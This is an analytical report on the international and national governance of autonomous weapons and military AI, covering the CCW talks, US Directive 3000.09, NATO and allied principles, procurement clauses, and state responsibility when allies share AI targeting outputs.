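The United Kingdom had a narrower complaint, about the word "traceable". The British delegate said that in technical usage it means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the decision logic behind its outputs, whereas some delegations seemed to think it meant tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Since the technical meaning is close to explainability, the UK thought the text would be clearer if it mentioned only explainability, but it did not object to keeping traceability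 if the text linked the two. It also wanted the clause to specify that the explanation should go to the people who decide on a system's development and use.

The UK was right about the usual meaning, but merging the two terms would have lost a distinction. An investigator who wants to know why a munition struck a clinic needs the stored sensor data and the model version, which an explanation given to the commander before launch does not supply. Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed solving this by adding a one-sentence instruction elsewhere in the text for states to keep records, such as operational logs, that let them review how a weapon functioned.

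Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham replied that the terms were already common in AI and robotics, and offered definitions suited to autonomous weapons. The group could have adopted or amended these definitions, so the objection justified defining the terms more than deleting them.

None of the four terms appears in the final report, according to Hankyoreh 21, which compared it with the June draft. In den Bosch's summary is consistent with this, mentioning only a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. That requirement is closer to predictability than to explainability. A commander can learn from tests that a seeker confuses two radar types in heavy rain, and so understand its likely effects, without anyone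 knowing why it picked a particular radar.

Mun A-young of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the talks in Geneva, said the deletion weakened the basis for working out what went wrong after an accident. Utrecht University had hoped that other paragraphs would preserve the substance of the clause if it was dropped. It pointed mainly to paragraph 32 for predictability, but the UN group deleted that paragraph too.

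### Whether the law already requires control

Paragraph 32 would have prohibited using a weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires. Of the two verbs, Israel wanted to keep only "limit". It argued that the law requires attackers to make a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information they have, but does not require them to foresee a weapon's effects for its use to be lawful. Additional Protocol I does refer to limiting effects in its definition of indiscriminate attacks. The United States considered the paragraph redundant because another one already required lawful use. Austria said it could not understand the objections, since the paragraph had been in the text for a long time without being challenged and fully reflected existing law.

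The ICRC and Pakistan made a similar argument about human judgement and control in general. The ICRC held that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, because they have to anticipate, direct and limit those effects to obey the existing rules. It did not think this necessarily required direct control over the weapon itself. Pakistan argued that people use judgement to establish what the law requires, and then use control to put that judgement into effect. On this view, a text that requires both judgement and control only spells out what the law already implies.

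Israel holds that the law requires a result and lets states decide how to reach it. It therefore sees human judgement and control as possible means of compliance, not as a separate rule. By Israel's account, the United States and South Korea also regarded the listed measures as practical tools for particular circumstances, not as requirements for every attack. Canada, which preferred the old phrase "human judgement and control", also denied that the measures were cumulative obligations. Pakistan thought the two sides were closer than they seemed, because the United States had itself proposed that people put their judgements into effect through direct or indirect control, including steps taken before use.

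The two views of human control differ on which weapons a government may refuse to buy. If the law implies control over effects, officials conducting a legal review could reject a weapon because nobody can foresee what it will do. If control is only a means of complying with the law, they would have to show that using the weapon would break some other rule.

The ICRC has the better argument about foresight. Israel accepts that attackers must assess expected harm, and attackers cannot do this for a weapon whose effects they cannot foresee. Utrecht University also argued that the rules on proportionality and precautions presume predictability, although no IHL treaty lists it as a separate requirement. The argument is weaker for the individual measures, because proportionality doesn't imply that every autonomous weapon needs an off switch or a limit on how many times it may fire.

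### What the Red Cross still wants

The ICRC does not think restating existing law is enough. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published before the final week, supported the draft as a basis for treaty negotiations and proposed two additions.

The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, including weapons that a person sets off by being present, coming close or making contact. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. The weapon would have to recognise civilians, and also soldiers who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender. The ICRC also fears that police forces would use these weapons, and that armed groups would acquire or modify them.

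The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a time but returns to carrying civilians before the strike. A tank's status rarely changes like this. The restriction would allow an autonomous weapon to attack a purpose-built rocket launcher but not a farmer's truck that fighters had borrowed to carry rockets. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the group had removed it by the time the ICRC wrote.

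These proposals are stricter than the human control requirement because they apply even to an accurate weapon that people supervise well. They are also easier to check, since an inspector can ask what a weapon's target profiles represent without having to judge whether its operator had enough time to think. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the organisation's law blog on 3 December after the talks had ended, again called for a ban on anti-personnel systems.

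### The November Review Conference

The experts asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, to endorse their text and decide the next steps. Austria told the parties beforehand that the report was well below its expectations because a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to use the text as the basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concluded that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but was enough to start negotiating.

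Political support for this was broad. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, while the CCW needs consensus.

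Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Neither proposal was adopted. The talks broke down just before five in the morning on 21 November after Russian objections, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

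The parties settled for a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028, and names Russia as the country that blocked formal negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to both Russia and the United States. Russia had told the parties in September that human control was important but that each state should choose what form it takes. It also said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

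### Divided allies and uncovered software

NATO members disagreed throughout. Belgium campaigned for a treaty within a year, while the United States opposed a treaty mandate. Türkiye joined the consensus in September but said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The United Kingdom asked only for a new mandate that could win broad support.

The allies disagreed on the details. Norway wanted commanders to be able to act on their judgements after launch, while Canada wanted control measures to depend on context. Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended engagements, and the UK would have accepted explainability alone. Allies can therefore accept the same report and still disagree about what a commander must be able to do during an attack.

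The report also leaves out most of the military AI now in use, because paragraph 25 does not cover decision support systems such as Habsora. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), makes the same distinction, treating a vision program that draws attention to objects but cannot respond to them only as assistance to a human operator.

Sari thinks the boundary may be less firm than this. Paragraph 25 depends on capability, so it could cover a sensor or an analysis program simply because that sensor or program may contribute to an attack by an autonomous weapon. States might then have to put such software through a legal review, as they do with weapons. Sari thinks it is unclear whether the group intended this.

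The criterion in paragraph 25 is whether a person intervenes, regardless of whether that person has the time or information to refuse. A program that only reports to a human officer would therefore still fall outside the paragraph's scope, however little the officer does. A manufacturer could probably take a weapon out of scope by requiring one click for every shot, the arrangement that Horowitz and Scharre's light bulb example was meant to discredit.

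## What national directives and NATO principles demand

The UN report leaves each country to decide how its own forces keep people in control. Officers and engineers therefore work mainly to national rules and, in NATO, to shared principles. These texts are often worded similarly because governments borrowed from one another. Most include little about working with allies.

### US Directive 3000.09

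Ashton Carter, then US deputy defence secretary, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense's January 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to the whole department, from designers to commanders in the field. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

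The directive does not define "appropriate". It also doesn't require anyone to approve each strike, although people often assume it does. A commander can exercise the required judgement before launch. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive bans no autonomous weapons and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

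An easier rule to test is that a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and must otherwise break off or ask an operator for further input. The anti-radar munition from earlier sections would have to stop if it drifted out of its 20-kilometre square. The rule would not protect ambulances parked beside a radar inside the square.

The Department of Defense requires that staff can inspect and audit a weapon's technology and data, which must be "explainable by relevant personnel". The word "by" means that staff must be able to explain the technology, which a trained engineer might do by describing the training data and the test results. The clause doesn't clearly entitle an operator to a reason for a particular output. A separate clause requires that trained operators can readily understand the screens and controls, and that these show what the system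 is doing.

Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the first stage, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials must confirm that the system has performed in tests as planned and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. If the algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially, the approval process must start again.

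Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects;
- supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by firing only at objects;
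- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

A Phalanx gun on a crewed ship is exempt under the second exemption. The anti-radar munition is not exempt, because it attacks a class of target, and neither the directive nor the chair of the UN talks treats a class as a specific group. If the crew selected one radar and the munition could only home in on that radar, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and would not need the review.

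The directive covers only weapons, so a program like Habsora, which just nominates targets, would not need senior approval either.

It is hard to know how strict the review is in practice. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no programme had met the criteria or some had received waivers, which the deputy secretary can grant "in cases of urgent military need". When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the revised process, the Pentagon declined to discuss particular weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a process but called the new directive an inadequate response to the risks. Outsiders cannot check whether the review has ever stopped a weapon, so it is mainly evidence of what the Pentagon intends.

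### What changed in 2026

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to make it an "AI-first" force. The strategy did not repeal the directive, but the accompanying order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

A more direct challenge came on 5 June, when President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the latest public text, from 2023, may no longer describe the whole policy.

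The memorandum gives some idea of what the update may contain. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An operator who notices a bad strike and withdraws the weapon from service would arguably meet that definition, even if nobody exercised judgement before the strike. The memorandum does not require explainability, and it requires interoperability only between American national security agencies. It mentions allies mainly as countries with which the State Department should share findings about foreign AI.

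CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July, argues that the update should extend to software. Modern targeting programs can combine sensor feeds, assign targets to drones and decide when to strike. A program that selects and engages targets without an operator is an autonomous weapon under the directive's functional definition, but people still apply that definition to the drone or missile that carries out the strike. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also argues for updating the definitions, but not replacing them.

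CSIS is right that the directive should cover more than physical weapons, but its proposal is ambiguous. Its definition covers only software that acts without further human intervention, which would still exclude a program that sends every recommendation to an officer. Yet CSIS also says the directive would then cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include most of the targeting process.

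Congress may settle some of this by law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies what that involves. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to allow supervision, provide a way to intervene or stop them, fall back to manual control, give operators adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The record-keeping requirement goes further than the directive, since an investigator could use the records to reconstruct a particular strike. The bill would also write the existing review into law and set up a repository for failures and near misses. It needs the approval of both chambers and the president's signature.

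The planned Autonomous Warfare Command will affect who uses these weapons more than which rules apply. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have an initial capability by 1 October. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. Congress must authorise a new unified command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation. The command would have good reason to want fast reviews, but its commander would still have to follow whichever version of the directive is in force.

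### The Pentagon's five principles and NATO's six

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for all its AI, including software that is not part of a weapon. AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, and that others can audit its methods and data sources. This definition mixes explainability with traceability, the same overlap that the UK complained about in Geneva.

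NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles in October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy:

- **Lawfulness:** members develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including IHL and human rights law where they apply.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** people use appropriate judgement and care, and there is clear human responsibility.
- **Explainability and traceability:** AI is "appropriately understandable and transparent", with ways to review and validate it.
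- **Reliability:** each application has a well-defined use, and members test it for that use throughout its life.
- **Governability:** people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system.
- **Bias mitigation:** members take steps to minimise unintended bias in AI applications and data sets.

NATO's six principles clearly resemble the American list. NATO added lawfulness as a separate principle and put explainability in a heading, but the text under that heading requires only that systems be "appropriately" understandable. None of the six uses the phrase "human control". An ally could satisfy them with a weapon that nobody supervises after launch, provided someone is responsible for it and it can be switched off. The principles are vague so that countries with very different views on autonomous weapons could accept the same list.

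NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, largely in response to generative AI. It kept the six principles but focused more on putting them into practice. The revised strategy calls for AI systems that work together across the alliance and for a shared testing and validation network, using test centres linked to DIANA, NATO's innovation programme. It also puts more emphasis on disinformation and other hostile uses of AI.

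The certification standard was meant to let companies and armed forces check a project against NATO's principles. NATO gave the job of writing it to its Data and AI Review Board, which has a representative from each ally. At its first meeting, in February 2023, the board set out to write a "user-friendly" standard by the end of that year. NATO does not appear to have published a finished standard since then. Without one, a British officer who hears that a Polish system "meets NATO's principles" has only Poland's judgment to rely on.

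### Britain, France and Australia

The UK has the most detailed rules of the three. Two of the five principles in its 2022 policy on defence AI concern explainability and human control. One requires that relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, with ways of achieving this built into the design. The other requires clearly defined means of human control throughout each system's life. The British text is more demanding than the American directive, at least on paper, because it mentions outputs.

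Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, turns this policy into instructions for staff. Each part of the ministry appoints a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks early and keep the assessment up to date, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The rules cover decision support and back-office software as well as weapons, which avoids the main gap in Directive 3000.09. But the project team still has to work out how much a given operator needs to understand.

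In 2019, France's armed forces ministry set out three principles: compliance with international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of commanders. It did not include explainability. In 2021, the ministry's ethics committee distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons, which France rejects, from lethal weapons with some autonomy, which commanders may use within limits they have set. The machine may not change those limits. It is unclear whether the UN text will include this safeguard.

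France rejects fully autonomous weapons, but by this the committee meant only machines that can alter their own rules of operation without any assessment by commanders. The anti-radar munition can't do that, so France could use it, even though it is an autonomous weapon in American terms. Two allies can therefore both have rules on autonomous weapons but apply the term to different machines.

Australia is not in NATO, but in 2021 its defence science agency published a more practical method for ethical AI, built around responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. Kate Devitt, who later proposed advance control directives, co-wrote it. The method is advice, not official policy. It includes a checklist, a risk matrix and, for riskier projects, a legal and ethical assurance plan that the contractor has to write. A government can require the plan as a contract deliverable, like a test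 report, so ethical requirements can go into ordinary procurement documents, although a contractor could still submit a well-written plan for a poor system.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. By late November 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, including the UK, France and Australia. The declaration is not legally binding, but it says endorsing states should ensure their own defence staff can audit their methods and data, train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias, and give senior officials oversight of high-consequence uses such as weapons.

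The February text said staff should exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment". The November text still called for appropriate care but dropped the reference to human judgement. It also omitted a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. More governments signed this weaker version, which is some evidence of what a broad coalition will accept.

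Support for the REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain, by contrast, has fallen. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series in The Hague in February 2023, where both the United States and China backed a short call to action. At Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", without China. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed the outcome text when the meeting closed. The 35 included Britain, France, Germany and Canada, all close US allies, but not China or the United States, which has NATO's largest military.

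The Seoul blueprint has the clearest wording on explanation of any of these documents. It says staff should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs of military AI. Governments may have found this wording easier to accept because the blueprint is not binding.

| Text | Explanation | Human control | Working with allies | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Staff can explain the technology and data sources | Weapons must allow appropriate human judgement | Approval for foreign transfers; guidance for combined operations | Yes, within the department, with waivers |
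| NATO principles (2021, kept in 2024) | AI is "appropriately understandable" | Clear human responsibility; ability to deactivate | Shared principles; common testing planned | Politically |
| UK policy and JSP 936 (2022, 2024) | Relevant people understand systems and outputs | Defined means of control throughout a system's life | An aim of wider UK strategy | Yes, within the ministry |
| French principles (2019) | Not among the three | Sufficient control; permanent command responsibility | Not among the three | As ministry policy |
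| Australian method (2021) | Traceability, supported by records | People responsible for each decision | No specific test | No |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Methods and data auditable by defence staff | Appropriate care; senior oversight; ability to deactivate | Endorsers discuss and promote the measures | No |
| REAIM blueprint (2024) | Staff can understand, explain and trace outputs | Appropriate human involvement | Cooperation and help with building expertise | No |

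### From a principle to a contract clause

An army has to turn a principle into a test before it can judge whether a supplier complies. For example, an army might want to apply NATO's explainability principle to a program that labels trucks in drone footage. The numbers in this example are invented, but somebody has to make the decisions it describes.

1. Decide who needs to understand what. The analyst has to judge whether this truck is really a rocket launcher. The certifier has to know in which weather and terrain the program fails.
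2. Describe what the supplier must deliver. For each label, the screen might show the score, the next most likely label and the part of the image that affected the result most.
3. Choose a measure and a pass mark. Testers could show trained analysts 200 labels, 20 of them wrong, and require them to catch at least 15 of the errors while taking no more than a minute over each label.
4. Put it in the contract, along with access to logs and test data and notice of any change to the model. If allies will rely on the labels, the army also needs the right to show them the results.
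5. Repeat the test after every update, and before using the program somewhere new.

Most of the texts stop before step 3. The Department of Defense directs its officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles, but the directive contains none. Years later, Congress was still asking for some of the groundwork for such requirements. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses and guidelines for buying new ones.

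Step 4 fails in a different way when the buyer is a coalition. National contracts give rights to the national buyer, and none of the texts in the table requires a country to secure the right to share test results. If an ally asks for them later, the supplier may treat them as a trade secret, or the government may have classified them.

An October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that officials do not always follow the Pentagon's guidelines closely when building AI weapons and other AI projects, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a separate audit of agencies' AI purchases, recommended that agencies collect lessons from past contracts and apply them to new ones. Otherwise, agencies may not reuse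 a good clause from one contract in the next.

The Pentagon's independent test office, which would have to check the results, is also stretched. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 weapon programmes on one fast-track route. Many of those programmes may involve no AI, so the figure doesn't measure oversight of AI weapons. But the Senate committee's bill would require the office to make sure that autonomous weapons work as expected, in a year when the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

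### Suppliers' limits on military use

The January 2026 order required the Pentagon to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, an American AI company, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

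In the June memorandum, the White House then made the government's position a general policy, ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises contractors, expects the memorandum's main policies to become contract requirements.

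The dispute matters for human control because the supplier's limit was stricter than the government's. Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons that pass the review, so a clause that excludes them adds a restriction. The government has a good case that a private company should not be able to switch off a tool during an operation, or decide which lawful weapons an elected government may have. A company would also struggle to check what happens on a classified network. But under "any lawful use", only the law limits these weapons, and governments could not agree in Geneva on how much human control the law requires.

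The ban on unapproved modifications could improve traceability, because the government would know about each material change to a model. Allies would also benefit if the United States told them about the changes it approved, but the memorandum doesn't require this.

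## Whose law applies when allies share AI outputs

A country that joins a coalition keeps its own legal duties. It may not strike a target just because an ally's lawyers would approve it, even when the target comes from the ally's AI system.

Zwanenburg (2014), in *International humanitarian law interoperability in multinational operations*, writes that the law differs between allies because they have ratified different treaties, they interpret shared obligations differently, and no central authority decides which countries are parties to an armed conflict. The United States and Türkiye are the only NATO members that have not joined Additional Protocol I. In Afghanistan, American forces were prepared to hunt down drug traffickers with ties to the Taliban, but lawyers disagreed over whether they were lawful targets.

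An AI model can hide a disagreement like this. If American analysts had labelled those traffickers as fighters in a model's training data, the model would label similar people the same way. An ally who received its output would see the word "fighter" but not the legal interpretation behind it.

### Caveats and national vetoes

National caveats are limits that governments place on their forces in a coalition. They may keep troops out of a region or narrow the rules of engagement, which govern when troops may use force. Governments classify their caveats, so the public mostly learns of them from the press. Zwanenburg cites a 2008 *Der Spiegel* report that German special forces in Afghanistan let a Taliban commander escape because they were not authorised to kill him.

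Countries also send officers, often called "red card holders", to coalition headquarters, where they can withhold their nation's forces from a particular strike. Articles of War's *Challenges of Intelligence Sharing in Targeting Operations* (2023), by the Dutch military lawyers Mehmet Çoban and Jochem de Hoop, describes how this worked in the air campaign against Islamic State. When the coalition asked Dutch F-16s to strike something, Dutch staff assessed for themselves whether it was a military objective, whether the attack was proportionate and whether Dutch rules of engagement allowed it.

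In one case the collateral damage software indicated that a strike might damage an important building nearby. The senior Dutch officer expected obstacles in front of the building to absorb the blast, so he overruled the software, and the building survived. The case is better evidence that national officers had real authority than that experience is valuable, which is the lesson Çoban and de Hoop draw, because one intact building can't establish whose estimate was sounder.

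How much intelligence those officers could see depended on their country. The United States supplied most of it, and the other members of the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had the fullest access. Other countries often received only a restricted file on each target. France checked these files against its own intelligence, but the Netherlands had too little of its own to do so. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and at least 70 civilians died. That September they hit a family home in Mosul that the coalition had mistaken for an Islamic State headquarters. According to Çoban and de Hoop, both attacks relied on insufficient intelligence.

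The Dutch had a national veto in both cases, but it didn't help, because an officer who cannot check a target has little reason to refuse it. If an AI model produces the target, the officer may also need to know how the model works and how often it is wrong.

### One target, three countries

In a hypothetical case, state A's model scans drone footage and marks a truck beside a farm as "rocket launcher, 0.85". An officer from state B, at the coalition's headquarters, approves a strike, and an aircraft from state C carries it out. B and C have joined Additional Protocol I. A has not, but customary law also requires it to take feasible precautions.

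The Protocol's duty to verify a target falls on those who plan or decide upon an attack. That includes B's officer. It also includes C's staff, because C decides whether to release its aircraft. It is less clear whether the duty covers A's analysts. They are arguably planning an attack if they recommend the truck as a target, but probably not if they only report that a camera has detected something.

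All three must do what is feasible, which depends on the time and information they have. The law doesn't expressly require anyone to be able to explain a neural network. If a second drone flies over and an analyst can see launch tubes on the truck, B's officer may have verified the target without knowing why the model scored it at 0.85. An explanation of the score matters more when there is no second source.

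A knows the model best, so it should know which objects the model confuses with launchers, the terrain where it has made errors, and how old the footage is. It should send those limits with the target. For its own records, A needs the images, the model version, the score and a note of anything its analysts changed.

B's officer needs to know how many of every 100 trucks the model scores at 0.85 in farmland like this would be launchers. The officer also needs an explanation of this particular label, like the one in the previous section's contract example. Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, reports that Neil Davison of the ICRC, at a panel, called such outputs only a "technical proxy" for a legal judgement. B's officer still has to consider the family in the farmhouse, and should record what the screen showed, what other sources staff checked and why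 the strike seemed proportionate.

C has the last chance to stop the attack. Its pilot cannot study a model's reasoning in flight, but can use a short description of what the truck should look like and when to call off the attack. Before take-off, C's national representative needs more information, including that a machine identified the truck. Suppose C's file contains a drone report, an intelligence summary and a map marker that all identify the truck as a rocket launcher. If all three come from the same model output, C has one piece of evidence that looks like three. Each report should therefore name its origin, and C should keep the file along with the aircraft's video.

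C may not get this information even if B has it, because intelligence services' third-party rule bars a country that receives intelligence from sharing it without the sender's permission. B may therefore be unable to show C the evidence that persuaded B's officer. C can still rely on its allies if it has good grounds to trust them, such as a record of how their earlier nominations turned out. Without such grounds, B's approval alone does little to show that C verified the target.

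### Responsibility for an ally's unlawful strike

If C's strike breaks the law, C is responsible for it, and A and B may also be responsible for helping. The main rule is Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A state that aids another's wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also be wrongful if the aiding state committed it.

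Moynihan (2016), in *Aiding and Assisting*, gives loans of airbases and exchanges of intelligence as typical forms of help. Access to a targeting model could presumably count as well. Milanovic (2021), in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, writes that the help must contribute significantly to the wrongful act but need not be indispensable. Sharing a target's location could easily meet that standard.

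The second condition in Article 16 favours countries with fewer obligations. If C's strike breaks a rule that binds C but has no equivalent in A's law, Article 16 does not make A responsible for helping. The two countries' duties can come from different treaties but must have the same content.

Lawyers disagree much more about the first condition. The article's text requires knowledge, but the Commission says in its commentary that the help must be given "with a view to facilitating the commission of that act". Those who think knowledge is enough say it would be absurd for a government that sells weapons to a buyer it knows will commit war crimes to escape responsibility because it only wanted the money. Those who require intent reply that a knowledge test would discourage useful cooperation, such as sharing intelligence about terrorists with governments that have poor records. Most states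 have not said which reading they accept, and the International Court of Justice avoided deciding the point in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia.

Milanovic thinks this is a false choice. He argues that a state is responsible if it wants to facilitate the wrongful act, if it gives help while practically certain that the help will facilitate the act, or if it deliberately avoids learning facts that would have made it certain. This reading handles the case of the arms seller well, and it would also stop a government from avoiding responsibility by not asking questions. But it is a scholar's interpretation, and it is hard to say how many governments would accept it because they have been silent on the matter.

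Suppose tests show that 3 in every 100 nominations by A's model are wrong. After a thousand nominations, A can be practically certain that some of the trucks were not launchers. That alone wouldn't make A responsible, because a reasonable mistake doesn't necessarily break the law of armed conflict and A expects its allies to check. A could become responsible if it learns that C bombs every nominated truck without checking any, because it would then be practically certain that C is neglecting its duty of precautions, and A's nominations make this possible. If A chooses not to collect reports on how its allies use the nominations, it risks being accused of deliberate blindness.

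A separate duty may apply sooner. Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for them. Governments dispute how far this reaches beyond their own forces, and the United States has rejected a general duty to secure other countries' compliance. The ICRC reads it broadly. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary*, the ICRC's 2025 commentary affirms that states owe some of these obligations to the whole international community, and that the obligations are not limited to the states doing the fighting. Milanovic argues that for serious violations, the duty forbids a state to share intelligence when it is aware of a real risk that a partner will misuse it. A risk that made misuse more likely than not would certainly be enough, and a lower but still serious risk probably would be too.

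The Court of Appeal in London found fault with such a risk assessment in 2019. It ruled that the British government had acted irrationally in licensing arms exports to Saudi Arabia, because it had not tried to establish whether earlier Saudi strikes in Yemen had broken the law. The case concerned arms export rules, but Milanovic sees no reason in principle to assess intelligence sharing differently. For a shared AI model, A would need a record connecting each nomination to what the ally did next and what the strike hit, but few of the documents in the previous section would require one.

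These rules apply only if someone has broken the law. If A tested its model properly, B asked sensible questions and C looked for signs of a mistake, the strike might still kill a farmer's family without any state committing a wrongful act. Çoban and de Hoop say that the attacks in Hawija and Mosul may have been lawful. Rules on complicity can discourage careless sharing, but they don't give victims a remedy for every error in shared outputs.

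### Relying on an ally's legal review

B and C may need to review the model themselves even if A's lawyers have already done so. For equipment, the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) says that British lawyers conduct a review even when another state has done one, because states have different obligations and interpret the same obligation differently. The policy covers software for processing target data, so Britain would have to review A's model if it bought it, even though the model does not fire weapons.

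The law is less clear if C never acquires the model and only receives its outputs. C's aircraft and bombs have presumably passed review already. A lawyer could argue that striking targets from a machine-made list is a new method of warfare, which Article 36 also covers, or that the list is just a new source of intelligence, which Article 36 does not cover. On the second view, a country could use a model's outputs for years without its lawyers examining the model. C would be wise to review the arrangement whether or not the law requires it.

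B and C can still save work by using A's evidence. Test results describe how the model behaves, which doesn't depend on whether French or American law applies, but each country has to reach its own legal conclusion. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that reviews should help inform commanders about how to use AI lawfully. If A's reviewers find that the model is unreliable near farms, that warning is more useful to B than A's conclusion that the model is lawful.

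But A may be unable to share the evidence. In *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS* (Articles of War, 2025), the legal researcher Davit Khachatryan considers what would happen if European allies bought Fury, an autonomous combat aircraft from the American company Anduril. Anduril treats the software's learned weights as trade secrets, and US export rules keep critical code in encrypted modules. Khachatryan argues that reviewers who cannot examine the algorithm cannot satisfy themselves that the aircraft can respect distinction and proportionality.

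That goes a little too far. Most lawyers would learn little from reading millions of weights, and could learn more from extensive tests in the conditions where B plans to fly. But B would need permission to run those tests itself or to see all of A's results, including the failures.

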